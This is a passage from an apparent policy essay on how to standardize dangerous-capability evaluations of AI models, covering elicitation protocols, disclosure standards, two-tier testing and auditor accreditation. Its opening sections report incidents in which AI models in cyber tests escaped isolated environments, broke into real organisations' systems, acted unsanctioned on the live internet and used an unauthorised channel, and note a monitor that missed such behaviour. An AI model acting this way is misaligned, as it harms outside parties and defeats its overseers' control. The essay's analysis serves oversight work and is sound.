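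So records make a failed search informative, but q remains an estimate, and judging it takes expertise.

### Harm from the tests themselves

The other objection is that searching for dangerous abilities can itself cause damage. Three organisations disclosed such incidents within about two weeks in summer 2026, all from tests of cyber capabilities in which they had reduced or switched off the usual safeguards.

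On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI had turned off the filters it uses on its public products because it wanted to estimate the models' maximum ability.

The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. An outside testing partner had built the environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident,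 from January 2026, that the first review had missed. It also withdrew its earlier view that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and were reckless in pursuing the task. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a single exercise across seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert member of the public prevented it.

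Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and outside testers lost time as a result. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and has since resumed them under new conditions.

These incidents are a weaker argument for fixed protocols than they may seem. OpenAI was running a benchmark of 898 set tasks, Anthropic's models were doing prepared exercises, and AISI described its test as routine. In each case the danger came from giving a capable agent a hard task, few safeguards and a way to reach the outside world. A laboratory that follows a fixed protocol can create the same conditions, and may do so more often because benchmarks involve many more runs. The incidents do count against the most open kind of open-world evaluation, in which an agent works among live services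 from the start.

### Containment rules

A standard can regulate where a search takes place and how it is supervised while leaving the search open-ended. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a common set of practices. By default, the test runs in a hardened, isolated environment with no internet access, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The tester also checks the environment for weaknesses beforehand, under close human supervision. The instructions state which targets and actions are in scope. During the run, a monitor tracks the model's reasoning and actions, ends the exercise if the model leaves that scope, and alerts a person.

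Testers must also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it. OpenAI's follow-up, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks before the incident. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other through an unauthorised channel. AISI likewise found that faulty instructions had made its exercise look impossible in some runs, although agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were sound.

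Ordinary standards tests suit rules like these. An inspector can try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, or stage an action outside the permitted scope and see whether the monitor stops it. Two laboratories should get the same answer, even if their experts use different methods once the search begins. However, the type of monitor matters. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the incidents, those that block actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, missed the most worrying case because it judged from the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

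Containment can make worst-case tests underestimate a model's capabilities, because the rules may exclude protocols that an adversary could use to get a higher score. Without internet access, for example, the agent being tested can't look up a new technique or download a tool as an attacker's agent could. Testers can recover some of the difference by putting copies of likely tools and documents inside the environment, but they have to guess in advance what the agent will need. The rule about solvable tasks is also hard to apply to tests of whether a model can discover something new, since nobody may know whether there is anything to find.

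AISI still allows internet access but will now require a reason each time, with finer controls on what the agent can reach. Anthropic also allows exceptions for unreleased models, after working out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

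## The case for standardizing how the search is done

Containment rules specify how testers supervise a search but let them choose the prompts and tools. A process standard also leaves that choice to testers, but it sets rules for how they search. It requires them to choose their best protocol on one set of tasks and test it on another, score every model in the same way, and record what they tried. Two teams may still end up with different prompts, which advocates accept as long as an outsider can see how each team searched and rerun its final protocol.

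### Fixed scoring, flexible prompting

The guide that NAAIMES wrote for outside evaluators gives the most detailed instructions. It separates two kinds of comparability. The first concerns how evaluators judge a model's outputs, which they should always do with the same criteria and graders. For example, two models might each write a laboratory plan with 12 of 20 steps correct. If one plan's grader requires 10 correct steps and the other's requires 14, only one model passes, although the plans are equally good.

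The second kind covers how the model generates its outputs, including the prompt and settings such as reasoning effort. How strictly to standardize these depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. An evaluator comparing the effects of different prompts should hold everything else constant, while one measuring what a model can do should look for a prompt that suits that model.

The number of attempts belongs to both kinds. Counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds is a scoring rule, but it also gives the model ten times as much computation, as a patient attacker might. NAAIMES asks evaluators to document this choice. A standard for danger thresholds would also have to set the number for each type of attacker or require scores at several numbers of attempts.

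### Separate tasks for tuning and for the final score

NAAIMES recommends that evaluators divide their tasks into three sets with no task in common:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 tasks | Trying things by hand and reading how the model responds |
| Tuning | 70–80% of tasks | Comparing prompts, settings and other elicitation choices |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of tasks | Measuring the final score, once tuning is over |

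The percentages are a starting point. The number of tasks in the tuning set is what matters, so an evaluator with 10,000 tasks would not need to use 7,000 of them for tuning.

The split guards against overfitting, which happens when a tester adapts a protocol so closely to particular tasks that the model's score on them no longer reflects how it would do on others. Suppose a tester has 100 hacking tasks and uses 5 for exploration, 70 for tuning and 25 for evaluation. The model first solves 28 of the tuning tasks, or 40%. The tester reads the failed runs and adds advice to the prompt, which raises the result to 42 tasks, or 60%. Half the gain comes from general advice, such as telling the model to save its notes, and half from hints that only fit certain tasks, such as the name of a folder that contains several answers. Only the general advice helps on the 25 unseen tasks, so the expected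 score there is about 50%, and reporting 60% would overstate the model's ability by 10 points.

Splitting the tasks makes the final score less precise. With 25 tasks, a score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 70%. Using all 100 would narrow it to about 40% to 60%. The split also works only once. If a tester dislikes the final score and goes back to improve the prompt, the evaluation set becomes a second tuning set, and the tester needs new tasks for the next evaluation.

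An attacker with a single target does not have to follow this rule and can keep adjusting the prompt until it works on that target. Testers could measure this by making such adjustment part of the protocol, for example by giving someone who doesn't know the answer an hour per evaluation task to improve the prompt.

### Recording the search

NAAIMES asks evaluators to log each change to a protocol, with the reason for it and its effect on the results. An entry might record that a tester raised the token limit because nine runs had stopped halfway, and that the tuning score then rose from 46% to 56%. Evaluators should also record the settings they discarded and explain their final choice. They should note whether the model's safeguards were on and describe any jailbreaks (attempts to get past those safeguards).

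Other people cannot check an evaluation from its summary score alone, so NAAIMES wants evaluators to keep the full logs of what the model received and produced, together with the model version, the host, the exact version of the test code and all settings. Evaluators should also label each log as debugging, development or final test. Without these labels, a tester could run the final test ten times and present the most convenient result as the only one.

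Evaluators should also read the logs, especially those of failed runs. A model may have misunderstood the instructions, put a correct answer in the wrong format or quietly refused. These failures lower the score without showing any lack of ability.

### What the guide leaves out

The NAAIMES guide is for evaluators who run existing automated tests on models. It excludes red-team testing of safeguards, assessment by domain experts, open-world evaluations, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do a task compared with something like an internet search. It also excludes agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, although NAAIMES says that many of the guide's practices apply to them too. The guide does not cover how to interpret results.

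Worst-case testing relies heavily on these excluded methods. Some of the guide's rules, such as logging every change, would transfer easily, but others, such as splitting tasks into tuning and evaluation sets, would not. A tester with a single two-week task has nothing to split, and dividing five such tasks would leave one or two for the final score. NAAIMES expects evaluators to combine automated tests with other kinds in layers.

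### AISI's protocol

For more detail on elicitation, NAAIMES refers readers to AISI, whose evaluation scientists spent two months standardizing how the institute runs elicitation experiments. Under the resulting checklist, researchers set a baseline, decide what type of analysis they will do, and run a pilot study before the main experiment. They also keep test data from leaking into the tuning and report their results in a common format.

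AISI's researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones, mainly so that colleagues do not repeat them. An outside reader could use the same record to judge how widely a team searched. A log of 40 failed ideas of different kinds is better evidence that a model lacks an ability than a log of two.

The checklist also covers elicitation technique. Researchers should find and fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that could improve performance. AISI treats the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms, which a working group coordinates. Those parts may matter a great deal, since AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have.

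AISI also uses elicitation to model attackers who differ in their skill with the techniques, their knowledge of the subject, and the computing power they have. A process standard could therefore specify separate searches, one limited to what an amateur could do and another with the resources of a skilled group.

### Reproducibility and strong elicitation in one legal text

Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for both reproducible results and a strong search. Independent experts wrote the code, which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). It is voluntary, but providers that sign it can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following it, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Appendix 3 governs the evaluations in the full risk assessment that providers must complete before they put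 one of the most advanced models on the market. Measure 1.2 exempts lighter checks during development (European Commission, *Safety & Security Chapter*, web edition).

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" with techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". At a minimum, providers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing, and match the tools the model is likely to have in normal use.

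The requirements for repeatable tests and worst-case elicitation are compatible because the glossary of the European Commission's code defines reproducibility narrowly, as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, techniques, code and conditions. Other researchers should then be able to "validate, reproduce, or improve on" the results, and the inclusion of improvement leaves room for an open-ended search.

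A provider could satisfy both the elicitation and reproducibility requirements by dividing the work into stages. It first describes the skills, money and time of the attackers in its risk scenario. Its testers then search freely on the tuning tasks, using at least the methods those attackers could use, and log what they try. When the search ends, they freeze the best protocol and run it several times on unseen tasks. Finally, the provider either gives the code, data, environment and elicitation techniques to an independent evaluator, who repeats the final runs, or shares them securely with the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these providers. The elicitation requirement applies mainly to the search, and the reproducibility requirement to the frozen protocol.

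### What developers have to disclose under STREAM

The AI Office may see all this material, but the public usually sees only the report that a developer publishes with a new model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how such reports should describe chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, each scored as one point, half a point or zero.

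Three of the criteria concern elicitation:

| Subject | Minimum, for half a point | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, and whether any matched the released one | An estimate of the difference in capability, if the developer did not test the released version |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get past them | How hard the testers tried, or why they did not |
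| Elicitation methods | How testers prompted the model and sampled its answers, and any tools, scaffold or further training | Detailed methods, including the training data, how testers designed the prompts, and limits on time or tokens |

In their criterion on model versions, McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without safeguards, because the version without them does not always show more ability, as many assume it does. On two chemical and biological tests, an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them. Training the model not to refuse may have damaged its performance.

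Another criterion covers whether the testers tried different conditions and what they found. In an invented example, a model scores 47.3% under standard elicitation, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also gets more resources and the best of five answers is counted. A reader who saw only the first figure would not know that more effort still raised the score.

Attackers could use full disclosure to copy a jailbreak or learn which part of a weapons project a model can assist with. Developers may therefore leave methods for defeating safeguards out of the report if they share them with at least one outside body, such as a government institute. If only sensitive details could show that the elicitation was rigorous, the report should include a statement from a third party that has seen them. Readers then have to trust that the third party was independent and knew enough to recognise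 a weak search.

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM is a standard for reporting evaluations, not for running them. A report can meet the standard even if its evaluations were badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to find the flaws. STREAM's criteria are also written for benchmarks and are not sufficient for red-teaming or uplift studies.

### What developers promise and report

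*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, covers the safety policies of 12 developers. OpenAI scored 90% on the paper's criterion for matching elicitation to likely attackers, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75%, and five developers scored zero. Anthropic and Microsoft both acknowledged that testers need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no quantities.

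The policies were weaker on outside checks. No developer scored above 25% for letting third parties vet or contribute to its test protocols. Anthropic scored highest for letting third parties replicate its evaluations, at 50%, but that involvement was still at the company's discretion. These scores cover written commitments, so a developer may do more or less in practice than its policy promises.

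Developers' reports on particular models give some evidence of what they do in practice. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compares Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers had reported by November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several techniques. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the entry is "Not Mentioned". These five may still have made an effort, but outsiders had nothing to check. Of the five, only xAI is on the Commission's list as a signatory of the code's safety chapter.

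The three developers that reported their methods made different choices. Anthropic reported results for five attempts on a virology test, OpenAI for 12 on hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind for 10 to 50 on cybersecurity tests. Even on the same test, a model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once about 41% of the time with five attempts, 72% with 12, and more than 99% with 50.

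OpenAI's policy earned the highest mark for elicitation, but the Future of Life Institute noted that the company's GPT-5 report did not specify which evaluations used custom training, scaffolding or special prompts. STREAM's minimum requirements include a list of the elicitation methods used in each evaluation, so a report with this omission would lose credit.

### An auditable search and a repeatable result

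A process standard lets an outsider check the work in two ways. The outsider can rerun the final protocol, and if the score holds, the result is repeatable. The search is also auditable, because the outsider can follow the records from the first prompt to the last and see how the team chose that protocol. Neither check shows that the team found the best protocol available, because the records cover only the protocols it tried.

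Two laboratories could follow every rule in this section and still disagree about whether a model exceeds a danger threshold of, say, 40%. The first laboratory tries 12 wordings of a prompt with one simple scaffold, and the model scores 18%. The second builds a new scaffold and trains the model further, and it scores 47%. Both laboratories separate their tuning and evaluation tasks, log every change and publish full details, and an auditor who reruns the two protocols gets close to the original score each time.

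The records would still be useful here. They show that the first laboratory never changed its scaffold or trained the model, so a regulator could reject its low score or order more work. Nobody could have learned this from the 18% alone. But this works only if the reader knows what else the laboratory could have tried, and even an expert cannot notice the absence of a technique that nobody has invented yet.

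A laboratory may also search weakly on purpose, since its client benefits from a low score. It could fill a log with 50 nearly identical prompts and still comply with every record-keeping rule. It could also leave out the one attempt that worked. Inspectors can detect some omissions by comparing the log with the computation that the model's host recorded. Padding involves no false entries, so inspectors could catch it only by judging the quality of the search.

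### Minimum effort, named techniques and qualified staff

Advocates of a process standard reply that it can set requirements for the search as well as for the records. Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's code already does so. It suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Under the appendix, testers should also get enough computation for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs or refusals that artificially lower the score. They should have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to its internal workings.

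The appendix also gives indicative qualifications for testers, such as a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a record of designing an established evaluation method for the risk, or three years of work in a relevant field. Independent evaluators, and not only the provider's own staff, must normally test the model. Providers can skip independent testing if the model is similar to or safer than one already judged acceptable, or if they search early and find no qualified evaluators.

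These rules would probably have caught the first laboratory, because a few days of rewording prompts falls well short of them. But they still measure the inputs to a search rather than its results. Twenty business days of testing may also be little compared with the effort a serious attacker would make. The code's rules on protecting models from theft describe an outside threat comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Over three months, such a group would put in 30 person-months, while a team of four testers would put in about four over 20 business days. The testers' better access to the model makes up for some of the difference, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how much. The code gives no comparable figures for the attackers whose elicitation skills testers must match.

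Requiring testers to use named techniques has a similar weakness. The code mentions scaffolding, tools, more computation, prompt engineering and further training. An inspector could easily check that a team had used each of them, but the team might have got little from them. Redwood Research gives several ordinary reasons why further training might not bring out an ability, including that it may need more examples than testers have, or that the model may do better with strategies no human would demonstrate.

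A list of techniques will also go out of date. The code avoids this problem by specifying the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and technology, but this gives inspectors less to enforce. A developer and a regulator can disagree about where the forefront is, particularly if the newest methods are secret. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's web edition, the experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the code regularly, such as every two years. They also wanted the AI Office to issue guidance between reviews, which could name current techniques while the legal text stayed general.

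A standards body could also test how well a team searches for capabilities. Researchers already run such tests on models they have trained to hide abilities. The standards body could instead use an older model on which other experts have reached a high score with an unpublished method. The team would have to come close to that score before anyone relied on its failure to find a capability in a new model. A team that reached 20% where others had reached 60% would fail, even if its records were complete. The standards body would need a fresh supply of such models, and a team that passed could still miss a method that works only on the newest models.

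## The case for a standard floor test plus separate expert probing

Under a process standard, one evaluation is supposed to both give a result that other laboratories can repeat and come close to the most an attacker could get from a model. The fourth position is to use a separate test for each job. Every model gets the same floor test, and experts probe some or all models with whatever methods they choose.

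### One test for comparison, another for the maximum

The floor test is a fixed protocol that a laboratory can run quickly and cheaply on every model. It gives the public a lower bound on each model's dangerous capabilities and a trend line across models as long as the protocol stays the same.

In probing, experts search for the model's true maximum, S(m), with methods tailored to that model. The results are of little use for ranking models or tracking a trend, but the floor test already serves both purposes.

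Separating the two jobs removes some compromises. The floor test can keep an old scaffold for years, which would be a serious fault in a test meant to find the maximum. Experts can drop a method after an hour without invalidating a comparison. They can also improve the floor test by writing down protocols that work, which the standards body can add to the next version.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a simple form of this design. Developers would first run benchmarks, which are quick and cheap, and follow them with in-depth red teaming if a model's score suggests that people could use it for serious harm as well as legitimate purposes. Red teaming costs more because domain experts spend a long time working with the model, but its results are more accurate because the experts can use sensitive details.

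*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies, defines four levels of assurance, which indicate roughly how much time and access the second tier might need. An audit at the lowest level typically takes a few weeks, with access to several versions of the model through its programming interface and to limited non-public information. The next level takes months and requires extensive company documents, staff interviews and partial access to the system's internals. Audits at this level also examine the company's practices, so only part of the time would go to searching for dangerous capabilities.

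### A rating that probing can only raise

The two tests will sometimes disagree about a model, so the standard needs a rule for combining them. In this design, probing may raise a danger rating and may never lower one that the floor test has established. Let F be the rating from the floor test and P the rating from probing, each on a scale from 0 (no dangerous capability found) to 3. The final rating is:

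R = max(F, P)

If a model gets a rating of 2 on the floor test and experts using other methods later get it only to level 1, the rating stays at 2, because the model has already done the level 2 tasks. If it gets a 0 on the floor test and the experts get it to level 2, the rating rises to 2.

The rule also limits the damage a lenient probing team can do. A developer with a bad floor result could otherwise hire friendly experts to explain it away, but under the rule such a team can at worst leave the rating where the floor test put it.

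A floor result can be wrong, for example because the answers leaked into the model's training data or a faulty grader accepted bad work. The laboratory should then correct the fault, run the floor test again, and withdraw the rating if the new result doesn't support it. Experts can report the fault, but the laboratory shouldn't lower the rating just because they failed to elicit the capability. The floor protocol must also be one that the relevant attacker could use, or the joining rule could make an overstated rating permanent.

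Taking the higher of two ratings also increases false alarms. If the floor test wrongly flags 2% of harmless models and probing independently flags 5%, about 7% of harmless models will get a rating that is too high (1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%). A standard can reduce these false alarms by counting a probing result only after the team has frozen its protocol and repeated the success on fresh tasks.

### Which models to probe

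Probing every model would be expensive, so the design also needs a rule for choosing which models the experts probe. In a hypothetical example, developers release 100 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous. The floor test costs $5,000 per model and identifies 6 of the 10. Probing costs $200,000 per model and identifies 90% of the dangerous models the floor test missed. Neither test produces false alarms.

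| Models that experts probe | Dangerous models found, on average | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | $0.5 million |
| All 100 | 9.6 | $20.5 million |
| The 6 that cross the danger threshold | 6 | $1.7 million |
| The 30 that cross a lower trigger | 8.7 | $6.5 million |

If experts probe every model, they find on average 3.6 of the 4 dangerous models that the floor test missed. If they probe only the 6 models that crossed the danger threshold, they spend $1.2 million and find no additional dangerous models, because the floor test has already identified all 6. They might still learn how dangerous those models are, and could raise a rating from 1 to 3.

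A lower trigger works better. Suppose the danger threshold is a success rate of 50%, but every model that scores above 20% goes to the experts. In the example, that is 30 models. Nine of them are dangerous, including 3 that the floor test missed, and the experts find 2.7 of those 3 on average. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* is consistent with either choice, since a score can suggest danger without reaching the danger threshold.

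The lower trigger helps only if the models that the floor test missed still score higher than most harmless ones. If the 4 missed models were scattered at random among the 94 that fell short of the danger threshold, the 24 extra models would include about one of them. The total found would be about 6.9 instead of 8.7, for the same money.

The results also depend on the experts' skill. If they exposed only half of the missed models, probing all 100 would bring the total to 8, and the lower trigger would bring it to 7.5.

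Compared with the floor test alone, the lower trigger costs about $2.2 million for each extra dangerous model found. Extending probing from 30 models to all 100 costs another $14 million and finds 0.9 more dangerous models on average, or about $15.6 million for each one. The extra probing would still be worth its cost if an undetected dangerous model had more than about a 1.6% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and detection would prevent that damage.

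### Executive Order 14409

The United States has adopted part of this design for cyber capabilities. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects classified networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

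Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

A common benchmark followed by closer access to the models that cross a threshold looks much like two tiers, but the public text does not specify what testing follows once the government has access. Specialists could spend the month searching for a model's maximum ability, or they could run the benchmark again. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, interprets the 30-day window as time for agencies to probe models for offensive and defensive uses. That is reasonable,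 and 30 days contain about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 the European code suggests for most evaluations. But the order allows at most 30 days and does not require a search for the model's maximum ability.

Because the threshold is classified, outsiders also cannot tell whether it marks a danger already found or serves as a lower trigger. In the example, that difference changed the number of dangerous models found from 6 to 8.7. The order has no rule for combining benchmark and probing results, so it is unclear whether a month of unsuccessful probing could cancel a high benchmark result.

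The framework might answer some of these questions, but the White House has kept it secret. In early August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the testing metrics were also secret. The White House still had not released the framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

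A classified benchmark can still screen models, and secrecy makes it harder for developers to train for the test. But it gives the public no minimum score and no trend line, which are two of the main benefits of a floor test. The scheme also doesn't cover every model, as a floor test would, because developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists voluntary participation as a possible gap, along with criteria that cover too few models and reviews that are too short to identify the risks. It also says it is unclear who would do technical work such as building the benchmark, and with what resources.

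### One body that sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside party with the necessary expertise can catch errors, and the Federation, a science policy organisation, argues that this weakens the framework's credibility. The order's wording is less clear than the objection suggests. It gives the director "such a determination" straight after a clause about setting the threshold, and does not separately specify who rules on each model. If the director does both, though, the problem is serious, because an official who can see a model's score before settling a secret threshold could move the threshold to get the preferred result without anyone outside knowing.

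The Federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for government agencies under long-term agreements that restrict outside work. They therefore don't depend on money from AI developers. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, so the Federation expects the extra cost and delay to be manageable. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

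This would give the government a second technical opinion from people with no financial stake in a model's release. The assessors would be less independent of the government, because the NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would appoint them and already pays for much of their work. They could still catch honest mistakes in the benchmark, but they would find it harder to challenge a threshold that the department wanted to keep.

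Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar separation for AI evaluation in general. Lawmakers would decide which risks require evaluation, standards bodies would decide how to test, and independent verification organisations, which are licensed expert bodies, would assess whether AI systems meet the requirements. A regulator or court would then use their findings as evidence in deciding what to do. Kalkar and colleagues think current plans for such organisations focus too narrowly on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so their proposals need some adapting to fit dangerous-capability tests. But the proposals do answer several objections to the two-tier design.

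### The danger that probing never happens

Critics worry that the floor test would become the only test anyone does. It's much easier to pay for, finish and explain to a legislature than open-ended probing. A government could make the floor test compulsory now and promise to add probing later, while developers advertise a low score as official approval. The public might then be more confident than before because of a test that misses 4 out of 10 dangerous models.

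It would help to label a model that has taken only the floor test "not probed" instead of rating it 0. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators distinguish what passed, what failed and what they could not assess. They would also accept a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence as a valid outcome, so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information.

Labels don't make anyone do the probing, but a standard can require it for models selected on grounds other than their floor scores. One possible criterion is training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators use it to decide which models need further scrutiny, because it is quick and easy to measure and outsiders can verify it. The paper treats compute and capability tests as complementary, because tests cost more but provide more information about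 a model's risks.

In the example, 70 models score below the lower trigger, and one of them is dangerous. Suppose 10 of the 70 exceed a compute limit. Probing those 10 would add $2 million, bringing the total cost to $8.5 million. If the dangerous model is among them, the expected number of detections rises from 8.7 to 9.6, the same as probing all 100 models, which would cost $12 million more. The extra probing would detect nothing if the dangerous model is a small one that its developer trained efficiently.

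Illinois already uses training compute to decide which models its safety law covers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes any later training that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a company cannot stay below the limit by splitting training into stages.

Regulators could also select models at random, as inspectors do in other fields. Kalkar and colleagues suggest reviewing verification organisations' work through a mix of random checks, high-consequence cases and credible complaints, and a regulator could choose models to probe in the same way. Random checks would rarely find a dangerous model. Probing 7 of the 70 low scorers at random would cost $1.4 million and have only a 9% chance of exposing the dangerous one. Random checks would be more useful for estimating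 how many dangerous models the triggers miss, though this would take years. If 35 probes over five years found no dangerous models, the regulator could be 95% confident that experts would find danger in fewer than about 8% of low scorers, which could still mean 5 models a year.

How a government charges for probing can also affect which models get probed. If each developer pays $200,000 when its model crosses a trigger, it has another reason to keep the score down. Spreading the example's $6.5 million evenly over all 100 models would instead mean a charge of $65,000 per model, whether or not experts probe it. Kalkar and colleagues propose compulsory fees paid into a common fund, with larger companies paying more. The fund would include a reserve for replication and retesting, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto the reserve's use.

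### Reviewing the experts' judgement

Another objection is that the second tier rests on judgements that nobody can review. A regulator might delay or allow the release of a model worth billions of dollars based on whether four specialists consider it dangerous.

The joining rule removes some of this difficulty, because probing changes a rating only when the experts find something, and the developer can challenge that finding by rerunning the experts' final protocol. A team's judgement that it has searched enough and found nothing is the hardest to review, but it leaves the rating unchanged. That judgement still matters, because a regulator will probably let a model with a low rating go on sale.

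For those cases, Kalkar and colleagues make useful proposals on reporting. Evaluators would record a plan before testing, setting out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need to reach a conclusion. They could change the plan later if they documented and justified the change. In the final report, they would connect each conclusion to its evidence, explain uncertainty and conflicting results, and list the conditions they did not test. They would also separate the findings of planned tests from those of exploratory work.

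Most of the important findings in expert probing are likely to be exploratory. The plan for such a search can specify the attacker the team is trying to match, the budget and the conditions for stopping, even though it can't list the prompts in advance. If the team planned to stop after two weeks without progress but stopped after three days, a reviewer can ask why. An exploratory finding should not count for less once the team has repeated it on fresh tasks.

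The developer would then have a set period to correct problems or dispute the findings with evidence. If it fixed a fault, the evaluators would test again and check that the fix had not caused new problems. A panel from other verification organisations that took no part in the original work would consider substantive disputes, and unresolved disagreements would stay in the record. A separate arbitrator would settle disputes over access to information.

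This procedure makes experts give reasons that other experts can examine, much as appeal courts review a judgment without hearing every witness again. The panel might notice a weak search or an unsupported inference, but it probably wouldn't notice that the experts had left out a technique its members don't know.

### Finding enough qualified teams

Few people can do this work. Kalkar and colleagues add that many of them are employees of the leading AI companies or evaluators those companies hire. Evaluators and developers often know each other and have similar ideas about where the risks lie, so they may overlook the same things.

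The number of teams a country needs depends mainly on the trigger and the length of a probe. If a probe takes 20 business days, one team can do about 12 a year. Three teams could probe the 30 models above the lower trigger, and nine could probe all 100. If each probe takes three months, as a deeper audit might, the same workloads need eight and 25 teams. Probing only the models above the lower trigger therefore saves scarce experts as well as money, and a floor test that picks out the right models makes the shortage easier to manage.

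Accreditation could help regulators identify qualified teams. Kalkar and colleagues would approve each organisation only for particular categories of work, so a team approved to evaluate AI tutors could not automatically evaluate cyber capabilities. Where no organisation has all the necessary skills, several could work together, with one responsible for the result. This would suit biological tests, for example, which may need both virologists and engineers who can build scaffolds.

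An oversight body would then check samples of each organisation's work. It could accept an evaluation, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. An organisation that drew unsupported conclusions would have to reanalyse the evidence or run more tests at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments and could lose its approval. Evaluators would receive no extra pay for favourable results or for finding more problems. This matters under the joining rule because a team paid per discovery would have a reason to exaggerate.

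Accreditation would not create more experts by itself, and strict requirements could reduce the supply at first. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore start with what an oversight body can check now, such as expertise and documented quality controls, and require validated methods as they become available. Their fund would also pay for training, shared methods and support for new organisations.

Lawmakers have begun to build some of the missing institutions. Connecticut has created a pilot programme that can approve up to five verification organisations. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to employees', which could give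 them better conditions for probing than most outsiders have now. But the arrangement depends on the companies' continued goodwill, and Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois has gone further than other states in requiring outside review, but its law does not require expert probing. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, compares the act with similar laws in California and New York and finds that only the Illinois act requires independent audits. The requirement applies to developers of covered models whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. The first audits are due from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

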